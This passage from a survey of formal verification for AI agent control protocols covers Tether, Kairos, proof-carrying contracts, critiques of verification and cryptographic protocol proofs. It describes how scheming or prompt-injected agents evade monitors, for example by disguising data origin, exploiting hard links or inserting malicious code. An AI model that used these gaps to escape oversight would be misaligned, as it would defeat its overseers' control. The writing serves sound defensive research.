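The Lean proofs start from the abstract actions, so they do not cover the step that infers those actions from operating system calls. An error there can let an attack succeed even though every Lean theorem is true. To test this step, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct answers, carried them out through many system mechanisms, and compared the engine's decisions. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers repaired gaps, one of which involved hard links, which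 give one file several names.

When Tether cannot infer data flows exactly, it errs on the side of caution. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. For instance, a search through a whole folder counts as reading every secret file in it.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). An AI monitor built into the coding tool Claude Code caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison somewhat favours Tether because its scope includes only runs in which it could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined its policy by trying it on benchmark runs, and the recorded attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

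Tether does not yet model background processes or database access, but it can refuse both. It cannot stop an agent from putting malicious code into a file the agent has permission to edit, because no label or network rule forbids the edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

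Tether recovers a useful guarantee for shell commands, but it needs a much larger trusted computing base than one would expect from PocketFlow's four actions. That base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the disposable file system, the network proxy and the inference step. A mistake in any of them could undo a correct decision by the verified engine.

A machine-checked proof can also cover a much smaller part of a monitor. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a separate program that authorizes an agent's actions and refuses them whenever something goes wrong with the authorization check. Dobrin and Chmiel proved this refusal rule for a mathematical model and also checked, within fixed bounds, the Rust function that makes the decision in the shipped program. The Rust check is closer to the running software than many protocol proofs are.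 But the rule matters only if every consequential action has to go through the program, which Dobrin and Chmiel state as a requirement on the deployment.

### Kairos: a hostile agent without a machine-checked proof

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the checkpoint further out, at the boundary of a small virtual machine that runs the entire agent, including any program it writes. The machine's only channels to the outside are its files, network traffic and terminal connection, and a monitor on the host computer controls all three. A tool call and a script that does the same thing look the same to the monitor, so the monitor does not need a typed list of actions.

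The monitor can release an effect, refuse it, or hold it while the agent carries on. Suppose a web page leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. The script could be legitimate, so the monitor holds it in a temporary copy of the files. When the agent next saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request. A second AI model, which decides what happens to held effects, then discards the script, using the attempt as evidence.

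Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorization. For confinement, they assume that the agent is fully adversarial and may attempt any operation. They claim that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside observes a refused effect. These claims follow in a few lines from the definitions, given three assumptions: there are no other channels, the host and monitor work correctly, and the AI model's supplier does not collude with the attacker. The argument is in prose, and there is no machine-checked proof of the design or the code.

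The reasoning is simple enough that checking it with a proof assistant might add little. Proving that the monitor's code is correct would add more, because the argument assumes this.

Hempel and colleagues offer measurements instead of a guarantee for authorization, the question of which effects the monitor should release. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks through planted instructions, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. On a related benchmark, an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure succeeded 8.8% of the time against an agent protected by Kairos and 52.4% of the time against an unprotected one. These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they test the policy and the second model but not the virtual machine's boundary.

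The second model keeps the agent useful. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused everything the policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, while attacks succeeded about as rarely as before.

The policy's decisions depend partly on where a value came from, for example whether a web address appeared in the owner's instructions or in an untrusted email. The policy identifies the origin by matching text, which assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise data to hide its origin. That assumption may hold for a hijacked agent that only follows planted instructions, but it need not hold for a scheming agent. Hempel and colleagues state that only confinement holds against an agent that disguises its data. The monitor would still control each of that agent's effects, but it could release a harmful one because it failed to recognize the data inside.

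## The case that a proof about a model is not security

The theorems about SAGA, PocketFlow and Tether concern models of those systems. Critics of program verification have argued since the 1970s that engineers should conclude less from such theorems than the word "verified" suggests. They had payroll software and missile warnings in mind, but most of their arguments and most of the replies apply equally to a gateway that checks an AI agent's payments.

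### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, restated it, used it and looked for errors. Even then mistakes can last. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. A formal proof about a program gets none of this attention, because it is long and dull. De Millo and colleagues thought people could believe such a proof only blindly or not at all. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for any real system.

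Two of their other objections do not depend on length. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so someone has to use judgement to get from one to the other, and no proof covers that step. Comparing a program with its specification is also informative only if the two were developed independently, but engineers usually revise each to fit the other.

Leslie Lamport, who answered with a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, later credited the paper with some excellent observations. His complaint was that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a fantasy of verification that only its most naive supporters held. (He added that there were quite a few of those.)

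The prediction about real systems was wrong. By 2009 researchers had verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. A program checks the proof, so people need to read only the specification and the model. The 1979 complaint still applies to those, for instance in the case of AITH, whose Tamarin model is available only on request.

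### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers disbelieved the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, points out that proving the warning program correct would probably not have helped. The program did what its designers intended, but they had left the moon out of their model of the sky.

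Smith distinguishes between a program, the model of the world it is based on, and the world it acts in. The specification uses the same model as the program, so a proof that the program meets the specification shows that two descriptions are consistent. He proposed calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

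In his example, the specification for a program that factors numbers asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 still passes.

Smith himself supplied part of the reply. Trying to prove something forces people to write their model down, and they often find bugs in the process. The gap between the model and the world also varies. Smith borrowed Terry Winograd's term "systematic domain" for an area whose objects and relationships people have defined in advance, such as a warehouse inventory. A list of approved payees is close to a systematic domain, so a theorem that the gateway pays only listed suppliers leaves a fairly small gap.

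Smith put more weight on experience than on proof, because people mostly accept programs that have worked reliably for a long time. Relying on experience is harder with a scheming agent, which could behave well only as long as doing so served its aims. A long clean record would be rather weak evidence about the agent, even though it would be good evidence about the gateway's hardware. This is a reason to want a proof that covers actions the agent has not yet tried.

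### Theorems about physical machines

Fetzer (1988) argued more broadly in *Program Verification* that deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee what a running program will do, because that is a physical process. For example, a proof of the gateway's code cannot rule out a faulty memory chip that changes the payee list.

In a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that his reasoning would also condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised such a guarantee. He had a point about Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing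 a program from its text.

Fetzer answered by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to real machines but is never conclusive. Hähnle's *Program and Code* similarly distinguishes a program, which is a mathematical object, from code, which runs, and uses the distinction to argue against a well-known claim that verification is impossible. Little of the dispute remains once people accept this distinction. Moon and Varshney, who make complete mediation an explicit premise, claim only relative verification. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later came to almost exactly Smith's conclusion, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

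### Three complaints about provable security

Cryptographers had a similar argument. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, examined several published proofs in the computational model and concluded that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is "of limited relevance" to the security of public-key systems and often produces misleading papers. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that these claims were obviously "utterly wrong" and rested on philosophical mistakes. He used an epigraph saying that one can build a cabin, but not a lasting building, without foundations. Ivan Damgård argued more mildly in 2007 that both theoreticians and practitioners tend to misunderstand what a security theorem means in practice.

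Part of the difficulty is that "the proof failed" can mean three different things.

| Complaint | How it could arise with the payment gateway | Does machine checking answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is wrong | The argument overlooks what happens when two approvals arrive together | Yes, apart from errors in the checker |
| The definition is wrong | The property permits ten payments on one approval | No, because the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong property |
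| The theorem is right but irrelevant to the deployment | The theorem assumes an honest agent, or the real agent has a second route to the bank | No, although a formal model makes the assumption easier to find |

Some proofs in cryptography are wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, with a proof that many people took to cover attackers who can request decryptions of other messages. Victor Shoup found a gap in that argument in 2001. Other cryptographers repaired it for RSA, and a team machine-checked a version of the repaired argument in 2011. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty inference in 1994.

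In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a researcher who had a formula that supposedly meant his operating system leaked nothing. Lipton proved on the blackboard that every function satisfies the formula, so it was true of any system, however leaky. The researcher was not embarrassed, and said that his team would have to find another formula to prove.

A definition can also be wrong because it assumes too weak an attacker. Toorani's *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) calls a proof useless if its model excludes attacks that happen in reality. Koblitz and Menezes's later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, likewise lists side channels, such as the time or power a device uses, under inadequate definitions.

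Koblitz and Menezes also object that a correct proof can guarantee too little to be relevant in practice. A typical proof shows how to turn any attack on a scheme into a solution of a hard mathematical problem. If solving the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps and the conversion multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁴⁰, the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁰ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can do that many in about 18 minutes. The theorem is true, and its definition of security may be excellent, but it gives almost no guarantee to anyone using keys of that size.

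A proof can be irrelevant even if it and its definition are both sound. For AI agents, the most important case is a proof that relies on an honesty condition, which fails when the agent is the attacker.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

Andrew Dickson applied the argument about models to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay responding to the guaranteed-safety programme. Dickson argued that proofs work on symbols, while the threats people fear most, such as engineered pathogens, involve biology that nobody can model completely or measure precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to matter.

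The programme's defenders answer the first part by saying that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee if it errs on the safe side. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge will hold by using an upper limit on the load, without predicting the stress in each bolt. This is a good reply wherever such a limit exists, but nobody has one for the effects of an unfamiliar DNA sequence on a human body, so Dickson's main point stands.

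On the cost of proofs about software, the evidence has gone against the sceptics. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day for each line of code, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He predicted in December 2025 that AI would take verification into the mainstream. Anthropic's work with Claude on open-source libraries, published in 2026, supports him. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* agrees that AI makes proofs abundant, though it still describes verified systems as rare and expensive. (Galois is a formal-methods company, with an interest in the demand for them.)

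Proofs have become easy enough to produce that some designs require one from the agent before every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent must attach a Lean proof to each tool call showing that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. If the agent tries to book an unrated partner hotel, the statement it has to prove is false, so it cannot produce a valid proof. The main theorem holds for every agent, including a malicious one.

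In the hotel example, no formula can define a good hotel, so the parties appoint an AI model in advance to judge photos and reviews, and the contract treats its verdict as the truth. The theorem guarantees a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is pleasant. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that specifies the wrong thing. Proofs that are easier to produce therefore answer the objection that verification is too laborious for real software, but they do not answer Smith's 1985 objection.

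Some current sceptics accept all of this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds speaks favourably of formal verification as one method in a portfolio, but objects to papers that substantially overstate what it can do.

### What the NIST result proves

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Vassilev's result is much narrower than a claim that every safeguard on an AI system must fail in this way, which would seem to make proofs about control protocols pointless.

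Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks some prompts. Let Γ be the set of prompts it blocks, which he shows to be infinite. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it. The theorem is that every checker has some true statement that it can never verify, whatever proof it receives. The statement in question concerns a prompt x in Γ and a number n:

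every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits.

The proof has four steps.

1. Only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in it.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Then a program could search through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output the prompt x it had found.
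3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. When n is large, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just verified. So the checker never verifies it.

The unverifiable truth is therefore about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will catch it. By Vassilev's definition, the policy blocks every prompt in Γ. In a sentence after the theorem, he concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not support that conclusion. A filter that refuses every prompt is a finite guardrail that no prompt evades. Such a filter is useless, but it shows that an impossibility theorem of this kind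 would also have to require the guardrails to let useful prompts through.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously and preparing to recover quickly. This advice is sound, but its support comes from the long record of successful attacks on AI systems, including those in a large public competition that Vassilev cites.

The result does not bear directly on protocol proofs, because it covers attacks through an AI system's prompt and does not model keys, signatures or dishonest parties. It also does not cover the payment gateway's payee check, although Vassilev includes approval workflows and policy engines among the guardrails, because a simple program can always correctly determine whether a payee is on a list.

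NIST's broader wording may well be true in practice, and every agent may have some prompt that turns it against its owner. The theorem about PocketFlow would still hold in that case, but a theorem that assumes the agent is honest would no longer apply. NIST's warning is, if anything, a reason to prefer proofs that assume nothing about the agent.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. This limit applies to gateways that read an agent's program and decide whether to run it. One of his examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A gateway can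 still approve only the programs it can recognize as safe, but it will then refuse some harmless programs.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all the unsafe ones. He then tested seven gatekeepers that took shortcuts instead of running the program for its full time limit, and each misjudged a program written specifically to defeat it every time. The random programs are a better guide than these hostile ones if the agent is merely buggy, but not if it is scheming.

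### Where the three views part

Few people on any side deny that a correct theorem holds in its model. They disagree about six things.

- **A dishonest agent.** Supporters of proofs against a network attacker think that unforgeable credentials still confine a dishonest agent to the authority its owner gave it. Supporters of proofs about the gateway want theorems that never mention the agent's honesty.
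- **Perfect cryptography.** Sceptics ask how many real attacks this assumption hides in symbolic proofs.
- **Complete mediation.** Both kinds of proof need it, and sceptics doubt that agents with a shell and a network connection meet the condition.
- **The running software.** A theorem about a protocol or an abstract machine may not hold for the program that somebody installs.
- **The proved property.** Supporters point to narrow rules about payees, files and budgets that they can state exactly. Sceptics reply that the harms people care about most do not fit such rules.
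- **AI authorship.** AI has made proofs cheap, but if the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it is unclear what remains of the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for.

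## What a theorem still says once the agent is dishonest

Most theorems about security protocols guarantee two honest parties something, such as a shared secret or certainty about each other's identity. The guarantee no longer applies if the agent is one of the two and is dishonest, but it can still hold if the agent is a third party interfering with an honest pair, such as the owner and the gateway. People who defend these theorems as a way to control agents tend to assume the agent is a third party, while their critics tend to assume it is one of the pair.

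### Three messages and two secret numbers

The Needham-Schroeder protocol illustrates both cases. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) assumes an intruder on every communication path who can copy, alter, replay or invent messages. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. The other three authenticate the two parties, A and B, to each other. The notation {M}Kb means M encrypted with B's public key, so that only B can read it.

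1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B create only for this run. Only B can read the first message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is at the other end. Only A can read the second message, so B concludes that A is there when Nb comes back. Both can then include the nonces in later messages to prove who they are.

The overseer of a scheming agent faces two problems that Needham and Schroeder set aside: how to force all communication to be secure, and how to stop particular parties from communicating.

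Eleven years later, *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) analysed the protocol in a logic of beliefs. Under one of the logic's rules, if P believes that only P and Q know a secret, and P receives a message containing it, P may conclude that Q sent the message. So when A receives Na in the second message, A can attribute that message to B. The only weakness the analysis found was that neither party can tell whether a public key from the server is current. Otherwise the result was favourable. A and B each end up with a secret that they believe the other accepts as shared by the two of them alone.

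The logic assumes that parties believe what they say. Burrows and colleagues allowed for hostile intruders but stated that they did not try to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal". They remarked of another protocol that a malicious party could simply reveal its keys to somebody else.

### An attack by an ordinary user

The protocol stood for 17 years before Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed in three pages how to break it. C, the dishonest party in the attack described earlier, is an ordinary user of the network with a key of its own. In the notation above, the messages are:

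1. A → C: {Na, A}Kc.
2. C → B: {Na, A}Kb. C poses as A.
3. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka. C intercepts this and forwards it to A as its own.
4. A → C: {Nb}Kc. A has found the expected Na.
5. C → B: {Nb}Kb.

C now knows both nonces and can keep posing as A. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, C can send B the two nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from "my account" to C's.

The 1989 reasoning fails at the rule about secrets, which in A's session with C requires that only A and C know Na. C makes this false by passing Na to B, and A then attributes to C a message that B wrote. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, called the 1989 proof incorrect. I don't think the proof can be fully defended by saying that Burrows and colleagues had excluded untrustworthy parties, because A, the party B wrongly authenticates, is honest. An analysis of two honest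 parties also has to consider what happens when one of them deals with a dishonest third party.

With the repair, the second message becomes {Na, Nb, B}Ka. When C forwards this to A, A expects C's name, finds B's and stops.

Lowe tested both versions with FDR, a program that exhaustively searches a model, and gave the intruder a legitimate identity. In the original protocol, A completes a run with B only if B took part, but B can complete a run with A even if A never contacted B. FDR found no attack on the repaired version in a system with one initiator and one responder, each running once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with real cryptographic algorithms in place of idealized ones.

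Suppose A is the owner in the payment example, B the gateway and C the agent. Under the original protocol, if the owner contacts her agent, the agent can then pose as her to the gateway. The repaired protocol prevents this however dishonest the agent is, which supports the view that ordinary protocol proofs can confine an agent. But the repair does not limit what the agent does under its own name, and if the agent is A instead, it can give Nb to anyone.

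### A secrecy lemma and its honesty condition

Lowe's intruder is a Dolev-Yao attacker with a valid key, so the model allows insiders, contrary to a common claim. The exclusion of insiders usually comes from the security goal, which most authors state only for honest peers.

Tamarin's name for a property to be proved is a lemma, as *AutoTam* (2026) explains. A typical secrecy lemma looks like this:

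for all A, B, n and i: Secret(A, B, n) at time i ⇒

- there is no time j with K(n) at time j, or
- there is a time r with Reveal(A) at time r, or
- there is a time r with Reveal(B) at time r.

Secret(A, B, n) records that A regards n as a secret shared with B. K(n) means the attacker knows n, and Reveal(X) means the attacker has obtained X's private key. The last two lines are the honesty condition. For any pair A, B and secret n, there are four possibilities.

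| Has the attacker obtained either party's key? | Does the attacker know n? | Does the lemma hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No, this is an attack |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Let A be the gateway and B the agent. Once the attacker has the agent's key, the lemma holds whether or not the attacker knows n, so proving it does not show that n is secret. The model represents a scheming agent by the same Reveal event as a compromised key, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that agent's sessions. Rewording the lemma would not help, because the agent is supposed to know n, and n cannot be secret from an attacker who is the agent.

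The lemma also applies to every other pair in the same run. If the owner and the gateway share a secret and the attacker has neither of their keys, the first two rows of the table apply to them, even though the attacker has the agent's key. Similarly, in Lowe's attack only C's key is revealed, but the attacker learns Nb, which B regards as a secret shared with A. The lemma is therefore false for the original protocol, and Tamarin could report the attack as a counterexample.

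Small changes to the condition can remove this protection. If the last two lines required only that the attacker has obtained somebody's key, one dishonest agent anywhere would make the lemma hold for every pair, and Lowe's attack would no longer violate it. Leaving dishonest parties out of the model has a similar effect. If no rule can produce a Reveal event and the attacker has no identity of its own, the proof covers only outside attackers, even though the lemma appears to cover compromise.

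Tamarin users can test for this omission. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes how they check that a model has at least one run in which the protocol achieves its purpose. The same kind of check could confirm that the model has a run in which the attacker holds the agent's key and completes a session with the gateway.

Some goals don't need the agent to be honest at all. The approval property from the payment example, with an honesty condition added, is one of them:

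for all p and i: Executed(p) at time i ⇒ there is a time j < i with Approved(p) at time j, or there is a time r with Reveal(owner) at time r.

The honesty condition includes the owner but not the agent. A proof in a model that can reveal the agent's key therefore has to cover runs in which the agent is dishonest, and it rules out unapproved payments in those runs as long as the gateway follows its script. A useful first check on any theorem about a control protocol, including those for SAGA and AITH, is whether the honesty condition includes the agent.

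A theorem that passes this check may still address too narrow a goal. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines five protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and finds that classical verification handles authentication, secrecy and channel integrity well. Verifying agents also requires reasoning about delegated authority and what messages mean.

### Theorems about stolen secrets

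The lemma above treats a party as either honest or completely compromised. David Basin and Cas Cremers developed finer models around 2010, in which the attacker can take particular secrets at particular times. In *Refining Authenticated Key Agreement with Strong Adversaries*, Lallemand, Basin and Sprenger list the attacker's possible targets as long-term keys, session keys, parts of a session's state and even random number generators. They developed a family of key agreement protocols against such an attacker and checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

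These models narrow the honesty condition. For example, a leak may be allowed only if the attacker obtained B's key before the session ended. A proof must then show that old sessions stay secret even if the key is stolen later, a property called forward secrecy. The table compares forward secrecy with three related properties, first for a thief who steals from an honest agent and then for an agent that is itself the attacker.

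| Property | What the thief takes | Guarantee against the thief | If the agent is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward secrecy | The agent's long-term key, after a session | The earlier session stays secret | The agent already knows what the session contained |
| Key independence | The key of one session | Other sessions stay secret | The agent has the keys of all its own sessions |
| Security under actor key compromise | The agent's long-term key | The thief cannot use it to pose as the owner to the agent | There is no honest agent left to deceive |
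| Post-compromise security | The agent's secrets, for a limited time | Security returns after an honest exchange that the thief cannot follow | The agent takes part in every later exchange |

The last row formalizes a point about key replacement. Replacing a stolen key restores security because the thief eventually misses something. This does not work against a scheming agent, because it receives everything its overseers send it.

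All four properties are valuable against hijackers who steal keys. They can also help against a scheming agent if the stolen secret belongs to somebody else, because the agent is then again a third party attacking an honest pair. Suppose the agent obtains the gateway's long-term key. Forward secrecy protects earlier messages between the owner and the gateway. Security under actor key compromise stops the agent from using the key to pose as the owner to the gateway. Post-compromise security lets the owner and the gateway recover once the agent has lost access.

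### Detecting misuse and assigning blame

Other theorems concern what honest parties can find out after someone has misbehaved. *Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, 2018) studies protocols that detect when someone has misused a key. It defines misuse as using a secret for an action that would not occur if everyone followed the protocol, so the definition covers a malicious owner of a key as well as a thief.

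Milner requires detection without false positives so that software can revoke a key without waiting for a person to investigate. The ANSI-41 standard for mobile phone networks included a mechanism for detecting cloned phones, but it raised so many false alarms that it was useless.

An attacker who steals a secret and never uses it may leave no evidence. Milner also shows that protocols that detect misuse have to be stateful, so parties must remember something from one run to the next. For example, suppose the agent and the gateway both count the requests made with the agent's key. A thief's request puts the gateway's count ahead, and the honest agent's next request reveals the difference. If the agent itself makes the harmful request, both counts include it, so comparing them doesn't reveal the misuse.

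A scheming agent may not be misusing its key in Milner's sense. If the protocol allows the agent to request any payment, it can request a bad one and still follow the protocol. Detection is more useful when the agent deviates from the protocol, for instance by signing one account of an event for the owner and a contradictory one for the gateway. Anyone who compares the two signed statements then has evidence against whoever controls the key.

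Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt gave a general definition of accountability in 2010. Their protocols include a judge, who examines the evidence and may issue a verdict such as "the gateway was dishonest" or, less precisely, "the gateway or the agent was dishonest". The definition has two requirements, each of which may fail only with negligible probability.

- **Fairness.** Every verdict is true, so the judge never blames a party that followed its script.
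- **Completeness.** Whenever a run violates the protocol's stated goal, the judge issues a verdict at least as precise as the designer specified.

In the payment example, the goal could be that the gateway makes only approved payments, and the gateway could be required to keep the owner's signature for each one. If the bank's records show a payment and the gateway cannot produce the matching signature, the judge blames the gateway. This is fair if the records are correct, because an honest gateway always has the signature.

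Accountability is more useful than the secrecy lemma when participants are dishonest, because its completeness requirement matters precisely when someone has broken the rules. MAGIQ's accountability property is narrower because it establishes only which agent sent a message and who owns that agent.

The judge can act only on violations of the stated goal. If the agent persuades the owner to approve a fraudulent invoice, every payment still has an approval, so the judge has nothing to report. The judge also cannot distinguish the agent from a thief who has its key, and it rules only after the harm is done. The prospect of blame may deter a company with money and a reputation to lose, but it is much less clear that it would deter an agent. The overseer mainly gains better evidence for deciding whose access to revoke.

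### A protocol with up to k compromised agents

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) includes dishonest agents in its threat model. The attacker controls the network and can compromise up to k agents, create new ones, and change an agent's tools without changing its credentials. The attacker cannot break the cryptography or compromise any "non-agent", a category that covers people, organizations and certificate authorities.

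The protocol arranges all these parties in a tree of certificates. An agent's certificate names its model, commits to a list of its tools through a hash, and limits what it may do. The agent can certify helpers but cannot give them wider limits than its own. A ledger records each interaction with both parties' signatures. A verifier can check an agent's work by replaying it, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs.

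Zhou's properties differ in how well they hold up against an agent whose declared model is itself the schemer.

| Property | What the argument relies on | What remains against a scheming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits never widen further down the tree | Signatures by honest parties higher up | All of it |
| Colluding agents gain no extra access | A separate check of each agent's certificate | All of it |
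| An agent loses access if its tools change | A hash of its current tools | Depends on whether the verifier gets a truthful list |
| The declared model produced the output | Replay on an authentic input | It holds, but the declared model is the problem |
| Nobody can secretly rewrite the ledger | The keys of everyone who signed later entries | Depends on which signers are honest |

The property about collusion turns the earlier argument about agents that pool their keys into a theorem. For any set C of colluding agents,

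Accessible(C) = the union of Accessible({v}) over all agents v in C.

Neither this property nor the one about limits depends on k. Their proofs work even if every agent is dishonest, because they rely on the honest people and organizations above the agents.

The ledger's guarantee, by contrast, depends on who is in the coalition, although the stated property doesn't include this condition. Zhou argues that changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes, and that repairing the chain requires the keys of all later senders. A coalition that held all those keys would not face this obstacle. Zhou does acknowledge a related limit, which is that a compromised sender and receiver can agree on a false record of a message between them.

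Replay comes with a numerical bound. Suppose an attacker replaces the declared model with one that gives a noticeably different output on a fraction p of prompts. The replacement passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to a small number α and solving for p gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

After n = 100 successful checks, with α = 0.01, the verifier can be 99% confident that the replacement differs on at most about 4.5% of prompts (p ≈ 0.045), assuming that the test prompts are a fair sample of the real ones. That would still allow about 450 altered answers in 10,000 requests. The bound is useful against a hijacker who swaps the model, but a scheming agent that runs its declared model can pass every check, because the verifier's copy has the same aims and produces the same output.

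A mismatch is stronger evidence of a swapped model for some models than for others. In Zhou's measurements, repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same prompt matched at 98.7% of character positions, but runs of Kimi K2.5 matched at only 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched at 11.4% on average. A poor match is therefore strong evidence of a swap when the expected model is Haiku, but weak evidence when it is Kimi.

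Zhou also staged seven attacks on a group of five cooperating agents, and the system detected all of them. In one, an agent with a valid certificate replaced its model's output with the attacker's text, and only replay exposed the substitution. Two other attacks spread planted instructions from one agent to the next. The ledger helped investigators trace the source of these attacks afterwards but did not stop them.

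Zhou describes the ledger as "formally verified", but the proofs are short prose arguments with no mention of a proof tool. Modelling the ledger in Tamarin would require an explicit honesty condition, including which later signers must be honest for an old entry to be safe.

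## What perfect cryptography leaves out

Proofs that a dishonest agent cannot come between the owner and the gateway usually assume that signatures, hashes and encryption are flawless. Real schemes have weaker guarantees, and many of the gaps appear when a dishonest participant chooses the keys or messages. A dishonest agent with valid credentials is such a participant, so this assumption matters more for control protocols than for protocols that only defend against outsiders.

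### What an unforgeable signature promises

Tamarin and ProVerif usually describe signatures with a single equation:

verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true,

where sk is a private key and pk(sk) is the matching public key. Any check that the equation doesn't make true fails. In the model, a signature therefore fits exactly one message and one public key.

Cryptographers ask for less. Their standard requirement, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, is a game between a referee and an attacker.

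1. The referee generates a key pair honestly and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages it likes.
3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the referee never signed.

A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. The referee generates the key, so the definition doesn't cover keys made by a dishonest participant, who might use a method that gives them unusual properties.

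Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, examined four behaviours that unforgeable schemes can have and that the usual equation rules out.

| Behaviour | What somebody can do | Some schemes that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Key substitution | Make a new key under which another person's signature also verifies | RSA-PSS, DSA |
| Malleability | Change a signature so that it still verifies | ECDSA, the original Ed25519 |
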